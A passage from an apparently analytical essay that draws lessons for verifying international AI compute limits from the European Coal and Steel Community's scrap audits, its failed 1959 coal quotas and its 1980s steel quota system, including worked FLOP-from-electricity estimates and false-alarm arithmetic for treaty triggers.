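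An authority could close the rest of the gap by using a less generous coefficient for firms that destroy their records. At 800 kWh per tonne, the firm in the example would have gained nothing. But if the authority deliberately chose a coefficient that overstated output, the estimate would become a penalty. The Court's justification in *Barge* would no longer apply, and the authority would have to hear the firm before imposing it.

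For AI, *T* is the penalty for being caught in a forbidden training run, which could include losing the model. A fine for missing logs would probably be smaller, so a compute agreement could instead give the operator a chance to produce other evidence, then count any computing that remains unexplained as forbidden training. Some honest operators would lose logs by accident, so the rule would be fairer if someone outside the company held a copy. The hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose to collect would at least prove that a record had existed.

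### The same calculation for a data centre

Leone's furnaces used 10,137,900 kWh in a year. A 10-megawatt data centre would use the same amount in 42 days. Power takes the place of the experts' kWh per tonne in the first step, and speed takes the place of the scrap ratio in the second:

chip-hours = kWh ÷ kilowatts per chip

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion allows about 1 kilowatt for each H100, including its share of the building. At that rate, 10,137,900 kWh is 10,137,900 chip-hours. With an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a sixteen-bit format, or twice that in an eight-bit one, and the usual range of utilisation, the same electricity could have produced any of these totals:

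| Utilisation | Sixteen-bit format | Eight-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40 per cent | 1.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.92 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60 per cent | 2.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.38 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls inside this range. Uncertainty about the power per chip widens the range. A server with eight H100s can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, which is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip without cooling and perhaps 1.4 with it. At 1.4 kilowatts, the lowest figure in the table drops to 0.52 × 10²⁵.

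The authority also has to know which chips are in the building. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, a rack of 72 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, and each chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. If cooling adds a tenth to the power draw, the electricity in the example could power up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the eight-bit format. The highest possible total would then be more than eleven times the lowest.

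If a verifier resolved every doubt in the operator's favour, as the High Authority did with its coefficient of 900 kWh, it would estimate this data centre's compute at about half the European threshold. A developer could exceed the threshold several times over and still pass. The High Authority lost little accuracy by using a generous coefficient because melting steel takes a fairly predictable amount of energy. The energy needed for computation varies far more between chips, and a power bill becomes useful only when inspectors have established the type of chip and the number format. Even then, utilisation varies by a factor of three.

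An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of three can sometimes still show that a declaration is too low. The developer in the earlier example trained on 16,384 H100s for 67 days and declared 0.97 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the cluster would have used about 26 million kWh. Even at 20 per cent utilisation in the sixteen-bit format, that much electricity implies 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the declared figure. Unlike the two calculations that Erben and colleagues recommend, this one starts from a number that the developer did not supply. The developer could most plausibly respond that the chips had spent part of the time on something else.

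### Training or serving users?

Inspectors cannot refute that defence from total electricity use, because an H100 draws a lot of power whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. When answering questions, the chip often performs fewer operations per kWh because it spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. An honest operator could therefore report high electricity use and a low FLOP total, and a dishonest operator could give the same explanation for a false total.

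The total also does not show whether there was one large training run or twenty small ones, or which cloud customer's work was being done. The second problem also arose at Leone, where the furnaces stayed in place but the electricity contract changed hands.

Training a model and answering users' questions also produce different patterns of power use over time. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause together to exchange results, then resume, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls at once. Meta's engineers described swings on the order of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1. Servers that answer users' questions work more independently, and their total load follows demand through the day.

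Software that identifies training relies on such patterns and on network traffic. Even with the 95 per cent accuracy that Ansari reports from cooperative tests, it would raise many false alarms. Suppose that one cluster in a hundred is carrying out a forbidden run, and that the software is right 95 per cent of the time both for those clusters and for the rest. Only about sixteen of every hundred alarms would be genuine. An alarm would therefore justify a site visit but would be weak grounds for accusing a government.

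An operator could try to mislead the software by running meaningless calculations during the pauses or using batteries to even out the load. Neither would necessarily look suspicious, because data centres already take such measures to protect the electricity grid. Some training also resembles ordinary service. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and the developer adjusts it according to how good they are. Much of the electricity goes into generating the answers, which is also what the chips do for customers.

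### Meters closer to the chips

A power company's meter misses any electricity the site generates itself. xAI, for example, ran gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. The High Authority dealt with this kind of problem by making firms certify that their bills covered all their consumption, but a certificate from the operator is only another declaration. Meters on the cables that feed the racks would measure power from every source. Inspectors would have to check that no rack had a second supply and that nobody had tampered with the meters.

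The main attraction of these devices is that they do not require a new chip, but they would have to protect developers' secrets. A meter that records thousands of readings a second can reveal something about the structure of the running model, so a developer would probably want a sealed device to analyse the readings on site and report only the result.

With rack meters, a verifier could also measure the coefficient instead of relying on the experts' figure. The High Authority could have asked Leone's buyer to melt a few test loads while an inspector watched the meter, which would have settled the argument about old furnaces and poor scrap. A verifier could similarly repeat a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip and measure the energy it takes. Scaling that up to all the declared work gives the electricity the site should have used. If the meters recorded much more, the operator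 would have to account for the difference.

This method does not require guessing the utilisation or the number format, because the test run would use the same settings as the original. It works only if the operator declares all its work in a repeatable form and the sample is representative. An operator could also hide a run by declaring work it never did, unless the verifier checked that the declared jobs were real. At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, even a 5 per cent error in the expected electricity could conceal the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach the European threshold in about two months.

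## The coal crisis of 1958 and 1959

The High Authority had good figures for the coal that the Community's mines could not sell, whereas it had to infer Leone's scrap from a power bill. Pithead stocks, the coal piled up at the mines, more than tripled during 1958. In May 1959 the High Authority asked for the treaty's strongest remedy, compulsory production quotas, but the Council refused.

### What the High Authority knew

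Demand for coal began to weaken in the third quarter of 1957 and fell faster from January 1958. The ECSC High Authority's *Septième rapport général sur l'activité de la Communauté* (1959) attributed this to slower growth, competition from oil and gas, and American coal. Imports from outside the Community had grown from 13.9 million tonnes in 1954 to 44 million in 1957. They fell to about 31 million in 1958, still far more than the market needed. Mines could not cut production quickly, so the surplus piled up.

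| | Output in 1958 (million tonnes) | Stocks, end of 1957 | Stocks, end of 1958 | Final stocks as a share of 1958 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany without the Saar | 132.6 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6% |
| Saar | 16.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5% |
| France | 57.7 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 13% |
| Belgium | 27.1 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 26% |
| Netherlands | 11.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6% |
| Italy | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Community | 246.4 | 7.3 | 24.7 | 10% |

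The stocks would have been larger if mines had not sent their workers home on some days. These idle shifts reduced output by about 3.9 million tonnes in Germany, 2.1 million in Belgium and half a million in the Saar and Italy together. The number of underground miners in the Community fell by 32,200, to 638,400.

The High Authority knew much less about coal that had not yet arrived. During the boom, governments let importers sign contracts for up to three years, although the coal market usually turned within two and a half years. Almost no government knew how much its importers had agreed to buy. From 1957 the High Authority pressed governments to find out, and complained that the answers were slow and incomplete. It had little power over importers, because for most purposes the treaty's definition of an enterprise covered only producers. A register of AI chips would have the same gap if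 it listed the chips in each data centre but left out those on order.

The High Authority made the first proposal for Community action in April 1958. It wanted to pay mines $1 for each tonne of saleable coal they put into stock, within limits, and to raise the money with a special levy of about 5 cents a tonne. The levy would have raised roughly $12 million a year, enough for 12 million tonnes. The plan needed the Council's unanimous assent, but the Council failed to agree in June and again, on a revised version, in October. The day after the second failure, the ministers accepted a temporary scheme, which the High Authority financed mostly from the ordinary levy.

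Other bodies were watching the stocks too. *Reply to the Sixth General Report of the High Authority* (Czernetz, 1959) records that in January 1959 a committee of the Council of Europe's assembly urged the High Authority to use its powers "to the full". But the High Authority itself was in no hurry to impose quotas. Its February report still presented the absence of quotas as a sensible response to the facts, and it sent the Council a detailed quota plan only in April, fifteen months after the decline had accelerated.

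### The plan for quotas

Article 58 provided for production quotas when falling demand had caused a manifest crisis and milder measures were not enough. To impose them, the High Authority had to consult a committee of producers, workers, consumers and dealers, then obtain the Council's assent. In the later treaty text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, a state could take the matter to the Council if the High Authority did not act, and the Council could order quotas by a unanimous vote.

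A quota has to start from some measure of what each firm normally does. The ECSC High Authority's *Programme d'action sur le marché charbonnier transmis par la Haute Autorité* (1959), dated 18 April, defined each firm's reference production as the average of its output and sales in 1958. Using sales alone would have cut production by the full amount of unsold coal and put miners out of work, while using output alone would have rewarded mines for digging coal that nobody bought. Belgian mines had produced 27.1 million tonnes and sold about 21.5 million, so their combined reference would have been about 24.3 million, a tenth less than their output. The same calculation gives German mines a reference only 3 per cent below their output.

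A firm that produced and sold more than its reference would pay $1 a tonne on the first 1 per cent of excess, $2 on the next, and so on up to $5. For example, a firm with a reference of 900,000 tonnes that sold 927,000 would pay $54,000. The High Authority would also charge $5 a tonne on stocks that grew beyond a small margin, and would give the money to firms that had stayed below their reference. States would limit imports to 17.4 million tonnes a year, a quarter more than in 1954 but 45 per cent less than in 1958.

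Over the next three weeks the High Authority softened the plan twice. Its *Aide-mémoire de la Haute Autorité* (1959) of 2 May let firms reach 105 per cent of their reference before they paid anything, and shortened the scheme from twelve months to six. The final version, *Propositions de mise en oeuvre des articles 58, 74 et 95* (1959) of 11 May, largely replaced past figures with forecasts for 1959. These added up to 242.4 million tonnes, just 1.6 per cent less than the Community had mined in 1958. Belgium would produce about 8 per cent less, while France could produce slightly more. A firm that sold more than its share would pay $5 for each excess tonne.

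### The vote of 14 May 1959

The ministers met in Strasbourg for nearly seven hours. France, Germany and Italy voted against the High Authority's plan, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it, according to Laybourn's report for Le Monde, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). Luxembourg at first gave only conditional support. CVCE's later overview, *The ECSC in difficulties*, describes all six governments as opposed to direct intervention, but Laybourn's report from Strasbourg is the better evidence on the vote.

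Article 28 gave extra weight to any state that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel, and only France and Germany did. The plan therefore needed either four of the six votes, including France's or Germany's, or a three-to-three tie with both countries in favor.

| States in favour | Result |
|---|---|
| Belgium, Netherlands and Luxembourg (the actual vote) | Fails, because neither large producer supports it |
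| The same three and Italy | Fails for the same reason, despite a majority of four to two |
| The same three and either France or Germany | Passes |
| France, Germany and any one other state | Passes after a second reading |

As long as the three smaller states supported the plan, France and Germany could have blocked it only by acting together. Italy's vote did not affect the result. The rule kept states that mined little coal from outvoting the large producers, but it also meant that Belgium, where the crisis was worst, could get quotas only by persuading a country that was coping better.

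### Why the governments disagreed

Germany put its objections in writing ten days before the vote. In the ECSC High Authority's *Considérations formulées par le représentant allemand* (1959), the German representative argued that ceilings on output would hold back firms that were modernizing. He also asked why the High Authority wanted to apply Article 58 while proposing to correct the article's defects. He was willing to use the High Authority's tonnages as a basis for action, but wanted producers to promise to respect them. He thought only Belgium needed special cuts. According to CVCE, Germany also feared a move towards a centrally controlled economy.

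France's position was more complicated. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, its industry minister, was presiding over the Council and had tried to find a compromise. After the vote he told reporters that most ministers considered the crisis limited, expected an improvement soon, and thought that a supranational authority should not restrict individual firms. TIME magazine quoted a blunter French objection, that helping the Belgians in this way would be "exporting unemployment into France". It also reported that Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. Italy mined less than a million tonnes, and the plan would have cut its imports from outside the Community from 7.5 million tonnes to about 6 million.

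Belgium had more than three months' output in stock and threatened to separate its coal market from the Community's. Luxembourg had no coal industry to protect, and its minister committed himself only after Jeanneney asked him repeatedly. The Dutch reasons are harder to establish. Quotas would have had little effect on Dutch output, since the country's forecast was close to its 1958 output, but the plan would also have cut Dutch imports by a third.

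More accurate figures for stocks and output would probably not have changed the result. The German government accepted the High Authority's tonnages but rejected its power to enforce them, and Jeanneney's compromise used the same forecasts. The ministers disagreed about who should bear the cost and who should have the authority to impose it. A verifier of AI compute can expect similar disputes even when every state accepts the verifier's measurements.

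The refusal was also not obviously a mistake, because coal was losing its market to oil and gas, and quotas based on past output could have kept the weakest mines open longer. But Jeanneney's colleagues were wrong to expect a quick recovery, as coal consumption kept falling through the 1960s.

### What the ministers did instead

That evening the Council agreed on measures for Belgium. It raised the money for partly unemployed miners from $2 million to $5 million, to pay them a supplement of 20 per cent of their previous wages until September. The Belgian government could subsidize lower coal prices under stricter High Authority supervision, and the High Authority would pay part of the labour costs of closing pits gradually. The ministers did not approve further stockpiling aid. The six governments would hold a conference on the industry's future within four months.

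Elsewhere, governments acted separately, limiting imports, helping buyers get out of contracts and letting mines reduce working hours. On the High Authority's recommendation, Germany had already begun to charge 20 marks a tonne on imports above a duty-free quota. Some of these national measures probably helped to reduce the surplus, as the High Authority conceded after the vote, but stocks were still growing.

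### Was the ECSC a paper tiger?

In *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, the political scientists Alter and Steinberg (2007) describe the vote as nearly a "death knell" for the ECSC. In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that its tools "were barely used until the 1980s". They argue that governments created the ECSC to manage coal shortages and German dominance, lost interest when neither problem materialized, and from then on used its institutions only when it suited them.

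The ECSC's price rules support this view. Steel firms had to publish their prices and keep to them, but in 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not. It responded by letting them deviate from those prices by up to 2.5 per cent, until the Court ruled this illegal. William Diebold, who published a study of the ECSC in 1959, took this as a sign that the High Authority could not enforce its rules. Ernst Haas, whose 1958 book founded the theory that cooperation in one industry would spread to others, saw the High Authority's response as usefully flexible.

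Haas also found that coal and steel markets were growing together and that trade unions and business groups were organizing across borders. The historian John Gillingham thought the ECSC's economic effects were slight. He considered it more important that the ECSC had ended the rivalry over heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganize Europe. Alter and Steinberg accept that the ECSC's reassurance about Germany mattered. The favourable accounts therefore credit the ECSC mainly with political effects, and they do not show that the High Authority could control an industry against the wishes of the large states.

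"Paper tiger" is still too sweeping a description, because the High Authority collected the levy every month, sent auditors into steelworks and charged firms for scrap they had hidden, all without needing a vote of ministers. Firms took its decisions seriously enough to challenge them in court. Alter and Steinberg count 226 coal and steel cases before the Court between 1953 and 1963, and suggest that the number later fell because the High Authority was making less policy worth contesting.

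The evidence suggests that the High Authority regularly used the powers it could exercise alone against firms, though not always effectively, but was weak where it needed governments to agree. The Council first approved quotas under Article 58 in 1980, for steel. A compute agreement could have the same imbalance if it gave inspectors broad access but left every response to a vote.

### Fixing the response in advance

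One way to avoid this is to write the response into the agreement. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes an AI treaty organization that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would automatically give its inspectors the right to visit a site. Some arms-control treaties let a state demand a challenge inspection of another state it suspects, but states tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make the accusation.

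A second approach is to give one government the power to block a risky training run in its own country, as Amodei's November 2026 proposals would. That government could act without waiting for foreign votes. But the governments of 1959 already had wide powers over their coal trade and mostly used them to protect their own mines. A government might similarly hesitate to stop its leading developer if it thought a rival state would let its own developers continue.

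Jeanneney's compromise of 4 May 1959, set out in *Suggestions faites par Jean-Marcel Jeanneney* (1959), fixed the response to overproduction in advance. Firms would have no individual quotas, but if output between July and December exceeded half the annual forecast by more than 2 per cent, the High Authority would impose a fine on the excess. Germany's forecast was 130 million tonnes, so the fine would begin at 66.3 million tonnes for the half-year.

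The weakness was how he divided the fine. If a forecast had no breakdown by firm, all firms would pay in proportion to their output, including those that had held back. At $5 a tonne, a firm with 1 per cent of the output would pay only 5 cents of the fine for each excess tonne it mined. Jeanneney offered a better alternative that charged firms according to how much they had grown since 1958. A national limit on compute would need a similar rule, because otherwise each developer could leave the restraint to the others.

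Changing the default would have made a bigger difference in 1959. If the High Authority's plan had taken effect unless a majority of states rejected it, quotas would have started on 1 June despite the three-to-three vote. The default could matter just as much in an agreement between the United States and China, where requiring both to approve a response gives each of them a veto.

Copying Article 28 would not solve that problem. According to Epoch AI, China has only about 5.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. If a large holder were defined as a state with at least a fifth of the chips, the United States would probably be the only one. No measure could then pass without its vote. China would have no comparable protection, and therefore little reason to sign.

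### The case against automatic responses

Automatic responses depend on choosing the right threshold, and the coal figures show how hard that is. If the treaty had imposed quotas in any country whose pithead stocks reached 8 per cent of annual output, France would have faced them at the end of 1957, before the crisis had properly begun. Germany would still have been below the threshold a year later, although its stocks had grown more than elevenfold.

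Part of the problem is deciding which stocks the threshold should count. At the end of 1957, about 65 per cent of the Community's stocks consisted of grades that were always hard to sell. Stocks of ordinary saleable coal were only 2.6 million tonnes, and they rose about sixfold the following year. A trigger that counted only ordinary saleable coal would have given a clearer signal, but someone would have had to choose that definition before the crisis. AI hardware changes much faster than coal, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect that inspectors would have to revise their procedures continually. They leave the calibration of the triggers to later work.

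False alarms would be common even with a good threshold. A treaty body that checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly raised an alarm in one check out of a thousand would have 52 false alarms a year. If two sites were cheating and it caught both, 52 of its 54 alarms would be false. The body could visit every flagged site, since that would mean about one visit a week. An automatic two-week shutdown would be much harder to defend, because it would nearly always punish an honest operator and would delay a 67-day training run by a fifth.

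Requiring a second, independent signal would reduce false alarms. If that signal was wrong one time in a hundred, the body would have about one false alarm every two years. But the two signals might not be independent, because a new type of chip could change both a site's power use and its network traffic, causing the same error in each.

The most serious objection to automatic quotas is that they would have taken effect without governments' consent. The French had hinted in 1959 that they might not obey an order to cut production, and the High Authority would have needed the help of the French and German authorities to enforce quotas in their countries. Sanctions against an uncooperative government needed a two-thirds vote in the Council, so the three governments that had voted against quotas could also have blocked sanctions. A state that expects to lose control in this way may also refuse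 to join, or may leave at the first warning.

This objection is much stronger against automatic penalties than against automatic inspections. A state that admits inspectors after a false alarm loses some time and secrecy, whereas a state that stops a training run may fall behind a rival. An agreement could therefore make inspections and the preservation of records automatic, but require a vote for lasting restrictions. It could also impose an automatic pause of perhaps ten days, which would end unless the members voted to extend it. An honest developer could tolerate that delay in a run that lasts for months, and the pause would keep a dishonest one from finishing its run before the governments could meet.

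## How the steel quotas of the 1980s were set

In October 1980 the Council approved production quotas for steel under Article 58, which it had refused to apply to coal in 1959. The Commission ran the quotas for almost eight years. They are the ECSC's nearest equivalent to a cap on compute, because the Commission had to choose a unit, calculate each firm's allowance and decide which firms deserved exceptions.

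### Why the Council agreed in 1980

World demand for steel fell at the end of 1974, while European firms were still building mills they had planned during the boom. French steelmakers called for a declaration of manifest crisis in 1975, but German companies opposed it. The Commission tried voluntary measures instead, as Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán (2021) describe in *Industrial policy and competition policy*. In December 1976 Henri Simonet, a vice-president of the Commission, introduced voluntary production quotas and encouraged the large steelmakers to form an association, Eurofer. From May 1977 his successor, Étienne Davignon, added compulsory minimum prices for some products, guide prices for others, and agreements with foreign exporters to limit imports.

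A firm has little reason to respect a voluntary limit if it thinks its competitors are ignoring theirs. Norman Tebbit, a British industry minister, described the collapse of the voluntary system to the House of Commons in January 1981 (Hansard, 1981). In his account, demand and prices slumped in the third quarter of 1980, and the Commission proposed tighter voluntary limits. Most producers accepted them, but some, mainly German and Italian, were reluctant, and the producers stopped trusting one another. The opposition's spokesman said more bluntly that some firms had cheated. By then Community steelworks were using only 58 per cent of their capacity, according to *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (1985).

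Every government except West Germany's supported compulsory quotas. Germany objected to so much interference in the industry, as it had in 1959, but gave way at the third Council meeting, on 30 October. Article 58 required only the Council's assent, which a majority could give, but the ministers compromised until everyone agreed. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán write, incorrectly, that the treaty required unanimity.

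Subsidies help to explain why Germany changed its mind. The treaty prohibited state aid to steelmakers, yet every government gave some. Britain alone spent £660 million in one year on British Steel's losses. German steelmakers were mostly private and received much less, so they had to compete with foreign rivals whose governments paid their debts. In *When Germany Accepted a European Industrial Policy*, which draws on the archives of three governments and the Commission, Warlouzet (2017) argues that a European solution suited Germany as a way to control its neighbours and avoid a costly subsidy race. In France, pressure from Brussels helped ministers to carry out unpopular closures, according to Alexis Moraitis, who studied French government papers from the period.

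In 1959, by contrast, Germany coped with its own coal surplus. A government that dislikes limits on compute might likewise accept them if the alternative were paying for an expensive race.

### From past output to a quarterly quota

The rules were in the Commission's Decision No 2794/80, which initially ran to 30 June 1981. Reischl (1981), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, explains them in a case that the German steelmaker Krupp brought. The calculation had six parts:

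1. **Products.** The quotas covered crude steel and four groups of rolled products, including hot-rolled strip (Group I) and light sections (Group IV). Tinplate and steel for making tubes were exempt.
2. **Firms.** A firm that produced more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter received a quota. Smaller firms only had to report their output.
3. **Reference production.** For each month of the quarter, the Commission looked at the same month in each of the three years from July 1977 to June 1980. It chose the one in which the firm had made the most rolled steel in all four groups combined. The firm's output of each product in the three chosen months was its reference production.
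4. **Percentage cut.** Each quarter the Commission set a rate of reduction for each group of rolled products. The rate for crude steel varied between firms, because it depended on which rolled products they made.
5. **Quota.** The firm could produce its reference production minus the percentage cut.
6. **Deliveries.** A separate limit applied to sales within the common market. For each group, the proportion of its deliveries that a firm sent to Community customers could not exceed the proportion in its twelve best months of the base period.

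Alpha Steel, a company with a new works, had a reference production of 80,803 tonnes of hot-rolled strip for the second quarter of 1981. The cut was 35.62 per cent, as Reischl's opinion on that quarter records, so its quota was:

80,803 × (1 − 0.3562) ≈ 52,021 tonnes

Suppose 80 per cent of Alpha's deliveries in its best months had gone to Community customers. If it delivered its whole quota, it could sell about 41,600 tonnes inside the Community and would have to export the other 10,400. Without this limit, a firm could have stopped exporting and sold everything in the market the quotas were supposed to support.

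Using each firm's best months made the cuts look larger than they were. If one firm made 100 tonnes in the first year and 80 in the second, and another did the reverse, they made 180 tonnes between them each year, but their reference productions add up to 200. A 20 per cent cut would leave them with 160 tonnes, only 11 per cent less than they had produced. For the last quarter of 1980 the Commission aimed to hold the Community's crude steel output 14.2 per cent below its level a year earlier, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1980).

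The Commission also chose its dates carefully. The base period ended three months before it proposed quotas, so a firm could not earn a bigger quota by raising its output once it heard about them. The decision took effect on 31 October but counted everything produced since 1 October. An Italian firm, Rumi, complained that this was retroactive. In his opinion on the Rumi case (1981), Reischl accepted the Commission's explanation that works running at half capacity could have doubled their output in October. The Commission had also announced its intention on 11 October, which left firms time to adjust.

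Later decisions took account of production since the quotas began as well as in the original base period, as VerLoren van Themaat (1983) notes in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General VerLoren van Themaat*. He welcomed the change because it made market shares less rigid. But it was less careful than the earlier approach, because a firm that expects this quarter's output to affect next year's quota has a reason to keep producing when orders are weak.

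### The papers behind the figures

On the day it introduced the quotas, the Commission also standardized the records that firms had to keep. It had required some documents for levy checks since 1974, but had found them insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Decision No 2795/80/ECSC* (1980) listed five kinds of record, which inspectors could use for both the levy and the quotas:

- a numbered and dated record of every cast, meaning each batch of molten steel
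- invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas, fuel oil and oxygen
- the manpower log book
- daily production for each machine, shift and product
- a book of stock movements

Firms had to be able to produce these records for the current year and the six before it. The Italian steelworks that destroyed their accounts in the scrap scheme had shown the need for this rule.

The list is well designed because the records describe the same steel in different ways. To hide 1,000 tonnes, a works would have to remove casts from a numbered series and change the production sheets and the stock book to match. It would also have to explain why it had bought electricity and oxygen for the undeclared steel, since the suppliers had their own copies of the invoices.

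The quotas also limited deliveries, and records kept at the works do not show where the steel went. The Community later used production certificates and documents that accompanied the goods to monitor trade in certain steel products between its members. The Irish parliament's *Irish Steel Limited* (1988) lists this monitoring among the measures still in force that year. An inspector can compare the accompanying documents with the works' own books, although the scrap certificates had shown that a document proves little if its issuer is dishonest.

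### Who deserved an exception?

The formula itself was simple enough for a computer in Brussels to apply. Most of the arguments were about adjustments to it.

Some of these concerned base years. Any base period favours firms that were busy at the time, and British Steel had lost output to a strike early in 1980. A firm that had voluntarily cut its deliveries before 1980 would also have had a lower reference production, so the decision let the Commission raise that figure. Alpha Steel objected that this penalized firms outside the voluntary programmes. Reischl answered, in his opinion on Alpha's first-quarter quota (1981), that compensating one firm for a sacrifice did not punish another that had made none.

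The Commission was less generous to early closures when it began to offer additional quotas in 1983. To qualify, a firm had to have carried out three-quarters of its planned closures since 1 January 1980, and from 1984 the requirement was 85 per cent. The most it could receive in a quarter was:

250,000 tonnes × share of total reference production × share of its planned closures completed

A firm with 10 per cent of the reference production that had completed 80 per cent of its closures in 1983 could therefore get up to 20,000 tonnes. Krupp and Thyssen wanted an earlier starting date, complaining that German firms had been closing plants since 1977 while subsidies had helped rivals delay. The Commission replied that their reference production already reflected the earlier closures. The German firms had the better argument about incentives, since rewarding late closures gives firms a reason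 to delay. But the Commission wanted further closures, and rewarding old ones would not have produced any.

**Special products** led to a dispute between Thyssen and the Commission over electrical sheet, a steel used in motors and transformers. In the first quarter of 1981, Thyssen exceeded its Group I quota by 3,851 tonnes, which it supplied to a maker of electrical sheet, and the Commission fined it. According to the Court of Justice's *Thyssen v Commission* (1983), Thyssen argued that demand for electrical sheet was strong, so no crisis justified a limit. The Commission answered that limiting only products that sold badly would give firms that made other products an unfair advantage. It conceded that, according to a later survey, the raw material for electrical sheet could be treated like tinplate.

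Thyssen also complained about timing. The Commission had set Thyssen's quota for the previous quarter at 1,159,701 tonnes, and the company had pointed out within ten days that this was wrong. The corrected figure of 1,227,736 tonnes reached it on 17 December, two weeks before the quarter ended. Quarterly quotas let the Commission respond quickly to the market but left it little time to correct its mistakes.

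The Commission would raise a firm's reference production if **new plant** started up after 1 July 1980 increased the firm's production possibilities by at least 15 per cent. Krupp had added a furnace to its strip mill. The Commission calculated an increase of 9.35 per cent for 1980, while Krupp calculated about 18.7 per cent, because the furnace ran for only half the year and Krupp counted it as if it had run for all twelve months. Reischl agreed with the Commission that the steel reaching the market was what mattered. But Krupp fairly objected that the later in the year a plant opened, the bigger it had to be to qualify.

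Any firm for which the quotas caused exceptional problems could seek hardship relief. Alpha Steel asked for a higher quota for the first quarter of 1981 because its steelworks was new. On review, the Commission found that it had calculated Alpha's reference production wrongly. It reduced the reference from 102,993 to 63,537 tonnes, then waived the percentage cut as a concession. This left Alpha with a quota of 63,537 tonnes instead of 74,433. Alpha lost little in practice, since it had used only about a tenth of its quota at the time.

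By 1982 demand for concrete reinforcing bars had collapsed with the construction industry, and many small firms in northern Italy made little else. The European Commission's *Commission Decision No 533/82/ECSC* (1982) gave the entire group relief by reducing their percentage cut by five points. In the third quarter, a small producer with a reference of 100,000 tonnes could make 58,000 tonnes, while a large steelmaker with the same reference could make 53,000. Thyssen and a German trade association sued, arguing that quotas should not change market shares. VerLoren van Themaat agreed that the relief did change them, but thought the treaty's requirement of fairness might go further than equal treatment.

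Later rules allowed a firm with few orders to sell part of its quota to a busier one after notifying the Commission. In *Cockerill-Sambre v Commission* (1987), the Court held that a transferred quota always counted for the firm that received it, whatever the two firms had agreed privately. A firm could transfer only the current quarter's quota, and returning it the next quarter did not change either firm's quota for the earlier quarter. If firms had been free to rearrange past quotas, one that had produced too much could have covered the excess with another firm's unused quota after the inspectors arrived.

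### Did the quotas help to close steelworks?

The quotas were due to end in June 1981. Producers reached voluntary agreements for heavy plates and heavy sections, but one German firm would not accept the necessary cut in hot-rolled coil, so the Council renewed compulsory quotas for coil and soon extended them to reinforcing and merchant bars. Coil and the products made from it made up about half of the industry's output. Tebbit told the Commons in July that producers were raising prices by 10 to 15 per cent (Hansard, 1981).

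West German crude steel output fell from 53 million tonnes in 1974 to 36 million in 1982, according to German History in Documents and Images' *An End to the Crisis is Nowhere in Sight* (1983). Most of that fall reflects weak demand, so it does not measure the quotas' effect. Capacity changed more slowly than output. A table in Hansard (1982) shows that Italian output fell by 6.6 per cent between 1980 and 1981, while capacity rose by 1 per cent.

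By March 1986 the Community had closed 32 million tonnes of capacity, which left about 140 million tonnes for hot-rolled products. According to the British account in Hansard (1986), Germany cut nearly 7 million tonnes, France 6 million, Italy more than 5.5 million and Britain just under 5 million, and much of the credit belongs to the rules on state aid. From 1981 the Commission could approve most aid only if the firm had a restructuring programme that reduced its net capacity. In June 1983 it authorized aid by nine governments and set a minimum reduction for each. Aid for investment and running costs ended after 1985, although governments could still pay for research, environmental protection and closures.

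The argument for the quotas is that they gave firms time. They raised prices, which reduced losses, and a firm that is not about to go bankrupt can close a works in stages and pay off its staff. The argument against them is that a quota based on past output protects a weak firm's market share, so the firm has less reason to leave the industry. The British government took the second view by 1988, when Kenneth Clarke, then a trade and industry minister, told Parliament that the quotas had kept British steelmakers from making full use of their competitive position (Hansard, 1988).

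The way the system ended supports the critics. About 30 million tonnes of surplus capacity remained. According to another answer in Hansard (1988), the ministers agreed in December 1987 that the quotas would lapse on 30 June 1988 unless they received guaranteed commitments by 10 June to reduce the surplus. The quotas ended. The prospect of keeping them had not persuaded firms to close their plants, perhaps partly because the market had improved. Since the quotas and the aid rules operated together, nobody can separate their effects exactly. But only the aid rules made payment depend on closure from the start, so they probably account for more of the 32 million tonnes than the quotas do.

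### Chips, FLOP or capability?

The steel quotas limited output, and the aid rules reduced capacity. A compute agreement could similarly limit capacity, by capping the number of chips a developer holds, or something closer to output, by capping the FLOP in each training run. It could also limit what the finished model can do.

| Unit of the cap | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Sellers' records can confirm the number | It does not restrict how the developer uses them |
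| FLOP per training run | A developer can plan for it before training starts | A developer can do many runs just below the limit |
| Measured capability | It is closest to the danger itself | The model has to exist before anyone can test it |

A limit on chips needs a conversion rate between chip models. If an agreement allowed 10,000 chips of any kind, a developer could replace its H100s with Blackwell chips and get about two and a half times the computing power. The limit would also have to be set as if every chip ran all the time, because a developer can put idle chips to work much faster than a government can send inspectors. The Commission had this problem in October 1980, when steelworks running at half capacity could have doubled their output in a month.

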